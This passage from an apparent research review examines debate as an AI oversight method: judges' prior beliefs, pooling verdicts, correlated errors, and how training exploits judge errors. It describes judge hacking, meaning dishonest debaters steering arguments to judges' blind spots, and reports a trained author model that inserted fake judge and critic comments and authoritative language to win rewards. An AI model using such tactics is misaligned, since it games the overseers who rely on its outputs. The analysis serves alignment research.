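Judges with the false belief still chose the false statement in 25 of 45 debates. If those verdicts had been training rewards, the dishonest debater would have earned more than the honest one. With only 45 judges, the true rate could be above or below one half, and neither group's change is statistically significant on its own after correction. But the direction of the result matters for training because nearly all real judges might hold the false belief on some questions, whereas the researchers balanced their sample so that about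 half did.

Judges with the false general belief gained 24 points, compared with 8.5 for those with the true one, mainly because the false belief made them more likely to start with the wrong specific answer. Debate corrected about a third of the judges who started wrong in each group (13 of 36 with the false belief and 6 of 18 with the true one), so the false belief did not make them noticeably harder to correct.

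Rahman and colleagues' published percentages allow the same count for their sessions:

| Claims and protocol | Wrong at first | Of these, corrected | Right at first | Of these, turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 165 | 74 (45%) | 283 | 43 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 173 | 79 (46%) | 275 | 85 (31%) |
| Science and technology, debate | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 39 | 16 (41%) | 41 | 18 (44%) |

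In both studies, more than half of the judges who started wrong were still wrong after a debate. Debate turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones than consultancy did, but it did not correct a larger share of the judges who started wrong.

An opponent would be expected to weaken the case for the truth as well as the case for a lie. Without one, a consultant can easily change a judge's mind, whether by telling the truth or by lying. In the COVID-19 study, when the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched sides 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong.

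Judges abandoned their first answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) where the consultant opposed it, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that disagreement with a consultant often provokes resistance. Over-reliance on the AI seems to have done more harm in those sessions than stubbornness. A consultant could also entrench a mistake. When it supported a judge's wrong first answer, the judge kept that answer in 81% of cases.

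In the COVID-19 debates, judges were less likely to give up a wrong answer when they had been more confident in it. They gave up 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more, but the difference was only about four points, well within chance. If the pattern is real, the errors that remain after debate come disproportionately from people who feel sure of a false answer. Those errors will not cancel where many people are sure of the same false answer.

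Recchia and colleagues' null result probably differs from the other two studies' results because the comparison was different. In their study, the AI gave its own answer and was right three times out of four, so people who deferred to it did well, and reading both sides helped only on the questions it got wrong. The consultants in the other studies argued for a randomly assigned answer, so people who deferred to them were right only about half the time.

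In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues did not test open consultancy, because their consultants did not choose which side to argue. Debate protects people from an adviser that lies half the time, but these studies do not show whether it works better than an adviser that gives its honest best answer and is usually right.

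### Debaters who were not trying to exploit beliefs

All three studies used prompted models that had not been trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judge believed, and they chose the false statements in advance. They say their results measure average performance and do not show how well debate would work against the most damaging false claims a debater could find.

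The arguments were fairly restrained. Rahman and colleagues had two language models look for persuasion strategies in the transcripts and counted a strategy only when both models detected it. The most common strategy was presenting conflicting evidence, which appeared in 67% of debates and roughly half of consultancies. The debaters also often urged the judge to think critically or offered alternative explanations. They rarely tried to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories.

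The protocol called for evidence-based arguments with citations, so this doesn't mean that evidence persuades judges better than stories do. A debater trained on verdicts could instead learn which false answers people already find natural. If it could choose its own answer, as in the original debate proposal, it could favour those answers.

One comparison suggests that knowing the judge's beliefs does not always help the dishonest debater. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play judges with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when neither did. But the debaters were not rewarded for exploiting this knowledge, and the judges were models, not people.

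### Whether a correction carries over to related questions

A debate that changed a judge's general belief could improve their verdicts on many other questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. For instance, a judge might read a debate on American policy in the 1970s, then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

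Judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it. Accuracy rose from 31% to 48% among judges with the false general belief and fell from 73% to 71% among those with the true one. The final accuracy is almost the same as when judges answered the question they had just read a debate about, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to new questions. The evidence for this is weak, because the result is not significantly better than chance and the difference between the two kinds of debate could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

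The design also made transfer more likely, because the researchers required each debater to argue in line with the general true or false statement. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, which refutes both the general belief and the specific claim. In an ordinary debate, which may narrow to a single disputed step, the honest debater could win without addressing the belief that led to the error.

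### Confidence as a filter

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, a training system could discard the verdicts they feel unsure about. Carro and colleagues tested this filter on verdicts from people who had read debates. Without it, 61% of the verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised this to 74%. A threshold of 85 kept only 28% of the verdicts, and 75% of those were right, so a quarter of the remaining rewards would still be wrong.

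Other experiments give less reason to trust judges' confidence. The most confident judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates were right less than half the time. Judges in the COVID-19 study were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

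Carro and colleagues found a similar problem with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Reading a debate also raised confidence, from 58 to 68, but accuracy rose too. A confidence filter may therefore help somewhat after debate but do harm after consultancy.

Even after debate, the filter can't tell apart a judge who followed the argument and one who was certain of a false answer from the start. It mostly removes hesitant mistakes, which are more likely to be random, and may leave the confident mistakes that many judges share.

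### Model judges

Models would give most of the verdicts in debate training, so how their prior beliefs affect them matters as much as how people's do. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models, most of which already knew many of the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

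The researchers then instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before debate and 8% after. With the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Both shifts were larger when it answered a related question after the debate. Debate thus seems to have strengthened whichever belief Claude was given, whereas it moved people with a false belief towards the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the people, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

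These results may reflect instruction-following more than belief. Carro and colleagues prompted each model to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these two instructions as contradictory. A learned judge would acquire its biases from the verdicts it was trained on, and they did not train any model that way.

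Rahman and colleagues had people and models judge the same debates. GPT-4o without an assigned persona was right 69.8% of the time, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time. The two agreed on 67.9% of verdicts. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 58%, which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. People and the model therefore tended to misjudge the same claims, so combining their verdicts would remove less error than their separate accuracies suggest.

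## When pooling verdicts removes errors and when it does not

A simple model separates the part of the judges' error that pooling their verdicts removes from the part that stays.

Give a verdict the value 1 if the judge sides with the honest debater and 0 if not. Let p(q) be the share of possible judges who would side with the honest debater on question q. One judge's verdict is then

verdict = 1 + b(q) + noise, where b(q) = p(q) − 1.

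The 1 is the correct verdict, which a perfect judge would always give. The bias b(q) depends on the question but not on which judge answers it. The noise is whatever differs between judges, and it averages zero. Averaging the verdicts of K independently chosen judges shrinks the variance of the noise to p(q)(1 − p(q))/K but leaves b(q) unchanged. More verdicts therefore give a better estimate of what judges like these think on average, but that average still differs from the truth by b(q).

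Some bias is harmless. If judges who would otherwise be right have a 10% chance of mixing up the debaters' names, b(q) is −0.1, but a majority vote still favours the honest debater. If b(q) falls below −0.5, however, most judges get the question wrong, so pooling their verdicts does not correct the error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more accurate than its individual members. His theorem assumes a question with two possible answers, judges who each have the same probability p of being right, and independent errors. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100% accuracy (Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

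*Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on a blockchain by jury vote, gives the formula for an odd number N of judges:

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N.

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of N, so each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time on a panel of three, 75% on a panel of 11 and 98% on a panel of 101. If p is 0.5, the majority is right half the time. If p is 0.4, the majorities on the same panels are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time.

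The theorem therefore supports large panels only on questions that most judges get right. Being right on most questions is not enough. Suppose questions come in ten equally common kinds, and judges are right 70% of the time on eight of them and 40% of the time on the other two. If judges err independently on any given question, majorities do as follows:

| Judges | Right on the eight kinds | Right on the two kinds | Right overall |
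|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

The panel of 101 raises overall accuracy from 64% to 80%, but it is wrong on the two bad kinds 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge. Someone who tracked only overall accuracy would miss this. The panel is also slightly less accurate overall than a panel of 31, because beyond 31 judges, accuracy on the eight good kinds can barely improve while accuracy on the two bad kinds keeps falling.

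In training, on the kinds of debate that a single judge usually gets wrong, the dishonest debater would win 60% of debates with one judge and 98% with the panel. Both would reward lying on average, but the panel would do so more consistently.

In this example, a narrower majority is some evidence that the verdict is wrong. About 71 of the 101 judges agree on a question of a good kind, and only about 61 on a question of a bad kind, so a training system could discard verdicts with narrower majorities. This would fail if judges were right only 30% of the time on the bad kinds, because the majorities would then be equally large.

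### How many judges a panel is worth

Judges who read the same debate and share the same education and habits of thought will not err independently across questions. Let ε be each judge's error rate, averaged over all questions, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. If an error counts as 1 and a right verdict as 0, each judge's error has variance ε(1 − ε), and any two judges' errors have covariance ρε(1 − ε). A panel of K judges has K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. Adding them up and dividing by K² gives the variance of the panel's mean error:

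ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is zero, the variance of the share of judges who err falls towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρε(1 − ε), where ε is each judge's probability of error. A panel of K correlated judges has the same variance as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.2, 101 judges are equivalent to 101/21, or about 4.8, independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 5.

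A correlation of 0.2 is plausible, since the verdicts of people and GPT-4o in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study imply one of about 0.24.

A low correlation between judges' errors can hide a serious problem, because ρ is an average over all questions. In the example with ten kinds of question, judges err independently on any given question, so the correlation comes entirely from some kinds being harder for everyone, and it is only 0.06. A researcher who measured 0.06 might think the panel was close to independent, even though its majority would be wrong almost every time on a fifth of all questions.

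### Random labels and predictable errors

Neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. Image classifiers have learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty randomly chosen labels for every correct one. For images of a 3, the twenty random labels include each digit twice on average, and the correct label raises the count for "3" to three. With enough examples, a network that learns these frequencies will still rate "3" as the most likely label.

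If a network can learn from data with twenty bad labels for each good one, a learned judge might seem able to learn from human verdicts that are wrong a third of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a reason in 2022 why human raters' errors might not average out. He argued that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their feedback includes those errors. The digit experiment tested only errors that had no connection with the image. Suppose instead that American annotators label the digits and mistake a European handwritten 1, with its long upstroke, for a 7 in 60% of cases. The network will learn to call such a digit a 7, because that is the most common label for a kind of image it can recognise. This would happen even if these digits made up only 1% of the images, so that the data contained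 far fewer wrong labels than the random data did.

A learned judge has the same problem. It pools verdicts even when each training debate has only one, because it generalises across similar debates. In the example with ten kinds of question, it would learn that the honest debater wins 40% of the time on the two bad kinds. If training used that probability as the reward, the honest debater would get 0.4 and the dishonest one 0.6. If training rounded it to a verdict, the dishonest debater would win every time. More human verdicts would only bring the judge's estimate closer to 40%.

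One reply to Yudkowsky is that networks may not copy human errors so faithfully. If the errors are rare and follow no simple rule, the truth may be easier to learn than the truth plus a long list of exceptions, and the network may not learn the exceptions. That seems plausible for the quirks of individual judges, but less so for a preference for long speeches or a widespread false belief, since both are easy to describe and common in the human writing that models are trained on. Whether debaters then exploit the errors a learned judge has copied depends on the training process, which the next section covers.

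### Biases that a design can cancel

Some systematic errors depend on features of the debate that are unrelated to the answer and that the people running the debate can control. Speaking order is the clearest example. Suppose the honest debater would win with probability m if order had no effect, and speaking first adds s to a debater's chance of winning. The honest debater then wins with probability m + s when speaking first and m − s when speaking second. If each order occurs half the time, the average is m, whatever the value of s.

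Judges can favour either the first or the second speaker. Liu and colleagues' judges may have strongly favoured the first. Carro and colleagues found that small open models preferred whichever argument came first, though their earlier work had found a preference for the second speaker in debates where the speakers took turns. Without any assigned beliefs, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 68% and 27%. Llama had been right 74% of the time before the debate, so a researcher who tested only debates where the correct side came first would have concluded that debate helps it, and one who tested only the reverse order would have concluded that debate harms it. Gemma had been right 72% of the time before the debate and did worse after it in both orders.

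Averaging over both orders gives 63% for Llama and 47.5% for Gemma. Swapping the order kept Gemma's preference for the first argument from favoring one side, but its verdicts were still no better than guessing. In the extreme case, a judge who always votes for the first speaker will split their verdicts evenly between the two debaters when the order is swapped. This is fair to both, but the verdicts contain no information about who is right.

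The same method works for any feature that an experimenter can reverse without changing the right answer. Randomly assigning the names "Debater A" and "Debater B" cancels out a preference for one name. A tendency to say yes cancels out if half the judges are asked whether a claim is true and the other half whether it is false. Length is harder to swap, but equal word limits have much the same effect.

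Swapping can't cancel the effect of a judge's false prior belief, because the belief favors the same answer each time. Jargon is an intermediate case, because an editor could rewrite both speeches in plain words before the judge sees them, but the rewriting might lose part of the argument.

Removing order effects also leaves most of the correlation between judges in place. Kohli had nine language models label the same items with the answer options in the usual order and then reversed, and the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges both times.

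### Panels of people

Irving and Askell asked in 2019 whether several judges do better than one, either by voting or by discussing the case. Carro and colleagues tried both with people who had read debates about science and technology.

To test voting, they took individual verdicts from three of their experiments and formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but had not yet discussed it. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any protocol with human judges. The improvement from before to after the debate was statistically significant for both voting methods (p = .028).

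These figures compare groups before a debate with the same groups after it, so most of the 19-point gain comes from the debate. The effect of pooling is the difference between the groups and single judges who had also read a debate. Across the three experiments, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Majority voting added about four points to this, and weighting votes by confidence added about three more, a difference of two groups out of 72. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority vote of three independent judges, each right 59% of the time, will be right 63% of the time, which is close to the observed 62.5%. But with so few groups, the observed figure could easily be ten points off, so the data can't confirm that the judges were independent.

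Group members' beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. After the debate, simple majorities were right in 83.3% of the groups where most members had started with the true general belief, and in 41.7% of those where most had started with the false one. Weighting votes by confidence raised the second figure only to 44.4%. Larger groups of people with the false belief would probably do worse. If such people are right 44% of the time on every question, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right about 11% of the time.

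After reading a debate, 127 judges discussed it in online chat rooms of two to four people for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. A system that weights votes by confidence should therefore probably record confidence before judges talk to each other.

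To answer Irving and Askell's question, voting may help a little, but a short discussion doesn't seem to. Longer discussions, or discussions among judges with different information, might work better.

### Panels of models

Model judges are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but they share even more of their errors. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small open models on judging whether solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They then formed all ten panels of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, and the worst was right 88.82% of the time.

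Three independent judges with accuracies like these would be right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues use the variance formula to explain the shortfall. They say the top judges make mostly the same mistakes, so a vote corrects few of them. Some of these shared mistakes may come from the automatic check that decided which solutions were correct. If it misread the format of an answer, all three judges would have been marked wrong together. The judges also saw the reference answer, which makes their task easier than judging a debate.

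Kohli measured the correlation between judges' errors directly. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two models was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

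Models from the same developer made only slightly more correlated errors than models from different developers, and the pair whose errors matched most closely was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly changed the panel's accuracy, even though Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights.

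In the same study, simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges. People may well be more independent than models, but this comparison favours them, because the correct label was whatever most of the 100 people had chosen. Errors shared by most people, which pooling can't remove, would therefore have counted as correct answers. Some of the models' errors on ambiguous sentences may also have been reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

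Carro and colleagues had panels of models judge debates. Their uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy. Panels of three were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 52.5% and 55.3%. Panels of seven were not significantly better.

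These averages are partly a result of the design, because the researchers gave half the panels a majority with the false belief. After the debate, three-judge panels with a true-belief majority were right 95.5% of the time and those with a false-belief majority 12.1%, so the average had to be close to 50%. The experiment confirms that a vote preserves an error that most members share, but it did not measure how often the members of a real panel would share one.

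When the copies discussed the case, many simply joined the majority. In panels of three, 25% of the judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges switched, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges with the true belief had been more confident than those with the false one, but they switched somewhat more often. This difference in switching was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the wrong side argued better.

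Carro and colleagues formed diverse panels by drawing judges at random from five models and giving them different demographic profiles. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels of the same size fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. However, the diverse panels' accuracy was 61.3% before they read the debate, so about half of the improvement recovered accuracy lost while reading it.

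The researchers changed the models and the profiles together, and either change could explain the result. The discussion may also have spread knowledge that some members already had. Most of these models knew most of the right answers before anyone assigned them a belief, and models in the diverse panels adopted the false belief less reliably. Spreading existing knowledge wouldn't help on questions that none of the members could answer.

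### Whether diverse juries would help

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed diverse juries in 2026 to reduce judge hacking, which means winning debates by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. They also warned that a jury whose members share a bias would not help.

Diversity can make the errors of a jury's members less correlated, so that pooling the same number of verdicts removes more noise. It can also raise p(q) by adding people who are more likely to get question q right. Only raising p(q) can correct the pooled verdict on a question that the original judges mostly got wrong.

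The results for people show how the second effect might work. After a debate, about 70% of the judges with the true general belief chose the right answer, as did 44% of those with the false one. If these rates held for every question, a jury drawn from both groups would be right more often than not as long as fewer than about 77% of its members held the false belief. An evenly mixed jury of 101 would be right more than 90% of the time, compared with 11% for one whose members all held the false belief. The real rates vary from question to question, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

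One judge per debate is enough to get this benefit. If each judge is drawn at random from a mixed population, the honest debater's average reward is p(q), the same as with a mixed jury. A panel makes each reward less noisy, but a long training run averages out that noise anyway. With a limited budget for human verdicts, recruiting a more varied pool of judges may therefore help more than asking several judges about every debate.

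It is hard to know which differences between people make their errors unrelated. Laddha and colleagues point out that building a panel with unrelated errors requires knowing who errs on which cases, which nobody knows when the right answers are unknown. Visible differences can mislead, as two studies show. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges and sceptics disagreed about the pandemic but were almost equally accurate on the claims they judged. In Kohli's, seven developers produced models with much the same errors.

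Diverse juries seem most useful when the population is divided on a belief, because researchers can find judges on both sides by asking a general question beforehand, as Carro and colleagues did. They protect least against mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as a false intuition about probability. Recruiting judges from other countries or professions can correct such a mistake only if some of them have learned to avoid it, and if those judges outnumber the rest or their votes count for more.

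## How training finds and uses the judge's errors

Pooling verdicts does not remove the errors that most judges share. The harm from these errors depends on how often they come up in debates, and training can make them come up more often.

### What a verdict reinforces

A language model writes by sampling, so it argues the same question differently in different debates. One speech cites a date, another uses jargon, and another misquotes the opponent. Training reinforces whatever won, based only on the judge's verdict, so it reinforces a false argument that wins as much as a true one that wins.

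In a simple model of learning, each round of training multiplies the odds that a speech contains a tactic by exp(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate and Δ is the amount the tactic adds to its user's chance of winning. Suppose one speech in a thousand uses jargon, and jargon adds 8.6 percentage points, the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured for one-sided devices. With η = 1, the odds grow by 9% per round, and after about 80 rounds half of all speeches contain jargon. A tactic that makes no difference on average has Δ = 0 and stays rare, even if it wins some individual debates.

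Training may find biases too small for the human experiments described above to show. By the usual statistical standard (an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level), it takes about 260 verdicts to tell a tactic that wins 58.6% of debates from one that wins half, and about 20,000 if the tactic wins 51%. None of those experiments collected close to 20,000 verdicts, but a training run with a model as judge can.

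Averaging over many verdicts removes random error from the reward, which helps the supervisor but also makes the judge's small, regular biases easier for the debater to learn.

### Natural and induced distributions

The *natural distribution* consists of the questions people ordinarily judge, in their ordinary proportions. The *induced distribution* consists of the questions to which trained debaters steer them. Let e(q) be the chance that the judge errs on question q, and let D(q) and D*(q) be the question's share of the natural and the induced distribution. The judge then has two error rates:

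natural error = Σ D(q) e(q)

induced error = Σ D*(q) e(q)

The judge's error rate on each question, e(q), is the same in both formulas, and only the mix of questions changes. Suppose the natural error is 1%. If the error is random, e(q) is 0.01 for every question, so the induced error is also 1% whichever questions the debaters lead the judge to. If the error is systematic, e(q) might be 1 for one question in a hundred and 0 for the rest. The induced error can then be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the mix of questions.

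How much the judge's error rate can rise depends on how much training changes the mix of questions. If no question becomes more than k times as common as it was before training, the new error rate is at most k times the original. A 1% error rate could reach 50% if the questions the judge gets wrong become fifty times as common.

A judge might know a lot about aviation but believe that nobody ever built a supersonic airliner. Few ordinary questions about aviation depend on that belief, so the judge would do well on a test. But a debater who has learned to exploit the belief could turn a dispute about American transport policy in the 1970s into one about whether such aircraft existed. A test on ordinary questions, however large, would not show how often this happens, because it estimates only the natural error.

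Honest debaters also steer the judge, and Irving and colleagues hoped that strong debaters would lead the judge to a point the judge can settle. This would make the induced error lower than the natural one, so training can raise or lower the error rate.

### One bad question among 300

Suppose that a debate follows a tree in which every claim rests on smaller claims, and the debaters choose which of them to dispute next. The tree ends in 300 questions, each simple enough for the judge to answer without further argument, and the debate can end at any of them. The judge gets 1% of such questions wrong, and always the same ones. The positions of these errors are independent of one another.

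The chance that the judge would answer all 300 correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that the tree contains at least one question the judge gets wrong. The honest debater defends the right answer at every end question, so any error there favours the opponent. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate needs only one such question. A judge who is right 99% of the time on the natural distribution could then give the wrong verdict in 95% of debates.

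Steering would gain nothing if the 1% were random error, because the judge would be equally likely to slip at every end question.

A more accurate judge helps less than one might expect if debates also become larger. The table gives the chance that a tree contains at least one error:

| Share of questions the judge gets wrong | 30 end questions | 300 end questions | 3,000 end questions |
|---|---|---|---|
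| 1% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

To keep the chance of at least one error across 300 end questions below 5%, the judge could err on no more than about one question in 5,800. Some protocols instead try to tolerate a small share of errors.

The 95% is a worst case, because the example lets the dishonest debater choose the whole route. Suppose a tree has 256 end questions, reached by eight successive choices between two branches. A dishonest debater who makes all eight choices can reach an error in 92% of such trees. If the debaters take turns choosing and both know where the errors are, the dishonest debater can force an error in fewer than one tree in a million. This is because, whenever the honest debater chooses, the dishonest debater must be able to force an error from either branch. The rules about who picks the next question can therefore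 matter more than the judge's error rate.

A fixed tree also leaves out the fact that real debaters write the branches themselves. A dishonest debater who can keep inventing arguments has more chances to find a question the judge gets wrong than one who chooses from a list.

The debater also has to find the error. Errors without a pattern are hard to learn, because a debater rarely meets the same end question twice and experience with one question doesn't help with the next. To exploit them, the debater would have to predict how the judge will answer a new question. A model much more capable than the judge might be able to do this.

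Debaters can more easily learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the 300 end questions fall into ten kinds, and the judge gets either every question of a kind right or every one wrong. The chance that a tree contains an error then falls from 95% to about 10%. But a debater who finds one question the judge gets wrong has in effect found every question of that kind, and can learn to bring the subject up in other debates. The biases in the earlier experiments, such as a false belief about aircraft or a weakness for jargon, follow this sort of pattern.

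### When both debaters use the same trick

Self-play gives both debaters the same skills, so perhaps their tricks cancel out. Whether they do depends on the trick. The following model is an illustration and does not come from any experiment:

log-odds of an honest win = truth advantage + honest side's device − dishonest side's device

A debater's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of their chance of winning to their chance of losing, so zero means an even contest. Suppose being right adds 0.5 to the honest debater's log-odds (the truth advantage), and a device such as jargon adds 0.35 to the log-odds of whoever uses it. The 0.35 is close to the effect in Liu and colleagues' regression, and the 0.5 is arbitrary.

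| Who uses the device | Log-odds | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 62% |
| Only the dishonest side | 0.15 | 54% |
| Only the honest side | 0.85 | 70% |
| Both | 0.50 | 62% |

Each debater gains by using the device whether or not the other does, so training should lead both to use it. Once both use it, the honest side wins as often as it did at the start. While only the dishonest side uses it, the honest side's lead in win rate falls from 24 points to 8, so honesty is still rewarded, but less.

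This supports the hope that equal debaters cancel each other's tricks, but only under two assumptions. The first is that the device helps both sides equally. If it adds 0.35 for the dishonest side and 0.15 for the honest one, the honest side wins 57% of debates. The second is that the truth advantage stays the same. Jargon from both sides might make refutations harder for the judge to follow, and if that cut the truth advantage to 0.2, the honest side would win 55% of debates even though the devices cancelled out.

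The argument fails for errors that favour one answer, such as a judge's false belief. The formula then needs another term that counts against the honest side in every debate on the subject. The experiment by Carro and colleagues gives a rough idea of its size. After a debate, 70% of verdicts were right among judges with the true general belief and 44% among those with the false one, which correspond to log-odds of 0.86 and −0.22. The difference is about 1.1, three times the value of the device in the illustration. Each group had fewer than 50 judges, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But a penalty of that size would outweigh the truth advantage of 0.5, and it would remain however skilled two equally matched debaters became.

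Even when the two debaters' tricks cancel out in the verdict, the model still learns to use them. Both sides end up writing jargon, for example, and users who later ask the model a question may get jargon in reply.

### Judge hacking

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive protocol, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims and then argue about one of them, as in the tree with 300 end questions.

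In a University of Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) describes the mechanism as steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He treats it as a hard version of the principal–agent problem, which economists study in relationships like that of an owner and a manager. The principal sees only part of the agent's work, and here the agent is also more capable than the principal.

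By this argument, a test of judges should measure how well they do in the worst case, over all the claims that an adversary could steer them to. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this crucial to know. Most experiments instead report average accuracy over a set of claims that the researchers chose, and a judge's average could improve while the worst case stayed the same.

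The theory shows that judge hacking is possible, but not how often training would produce it. A debater might find it easier to be right than to learn the judge's blind spots. Training runs provide some evidence about which one debaters learn to do.

### Early evidence from trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on two-option questions about long texts. Each debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. As the debaters got better at winning, the language model judging them became more accurate, even though the training didn't use the correct answers. The judge did not become more accurate when the researchers trained consultants the same way.

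This is the expected result if skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one, at least on questions that a passage of text can settle. But the debaters did not choose which answer to defend, so the experiment did not test whether training leads a model to choose correct answers on its own.

### Training without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tested this and measured how the judge's errors affected the answers. They trained the same model on mathematics problems in three ways. In the baseline, the author wrote solutions and the judge marked them without hearing from a critic. In debate, a critic attacked each solution before the judge marked it. In the third version, an automatic check against the known answer replaced the judge, which shows roughly what a perfect reward could achieve. The first two versions used the known answers only for measurement.

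They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepted, FN the number of right solutions it rejected, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejected, and FP the number of wrong solutions it accepted. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC as evidence of hacking. The measure can detect a judge who accepts too many wrong solutions or rejects too many right ones.

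In the baseline, the author's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The author's accuracy peaked early and then declined. Its solutions began to include authoritative language, claims that the problem itself was flawed, and comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained these fake comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

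The author learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge was shown two of the author's solutions and asked which was better, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The judge can compare the two solutions, but has no critic to point out what is wrong with the first.

Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the problem is inherent in any method that trains a model on its own verdicts without a reference answer.

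### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the author's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The peak was also slightly higher:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Check against the known answer | 77.3% |

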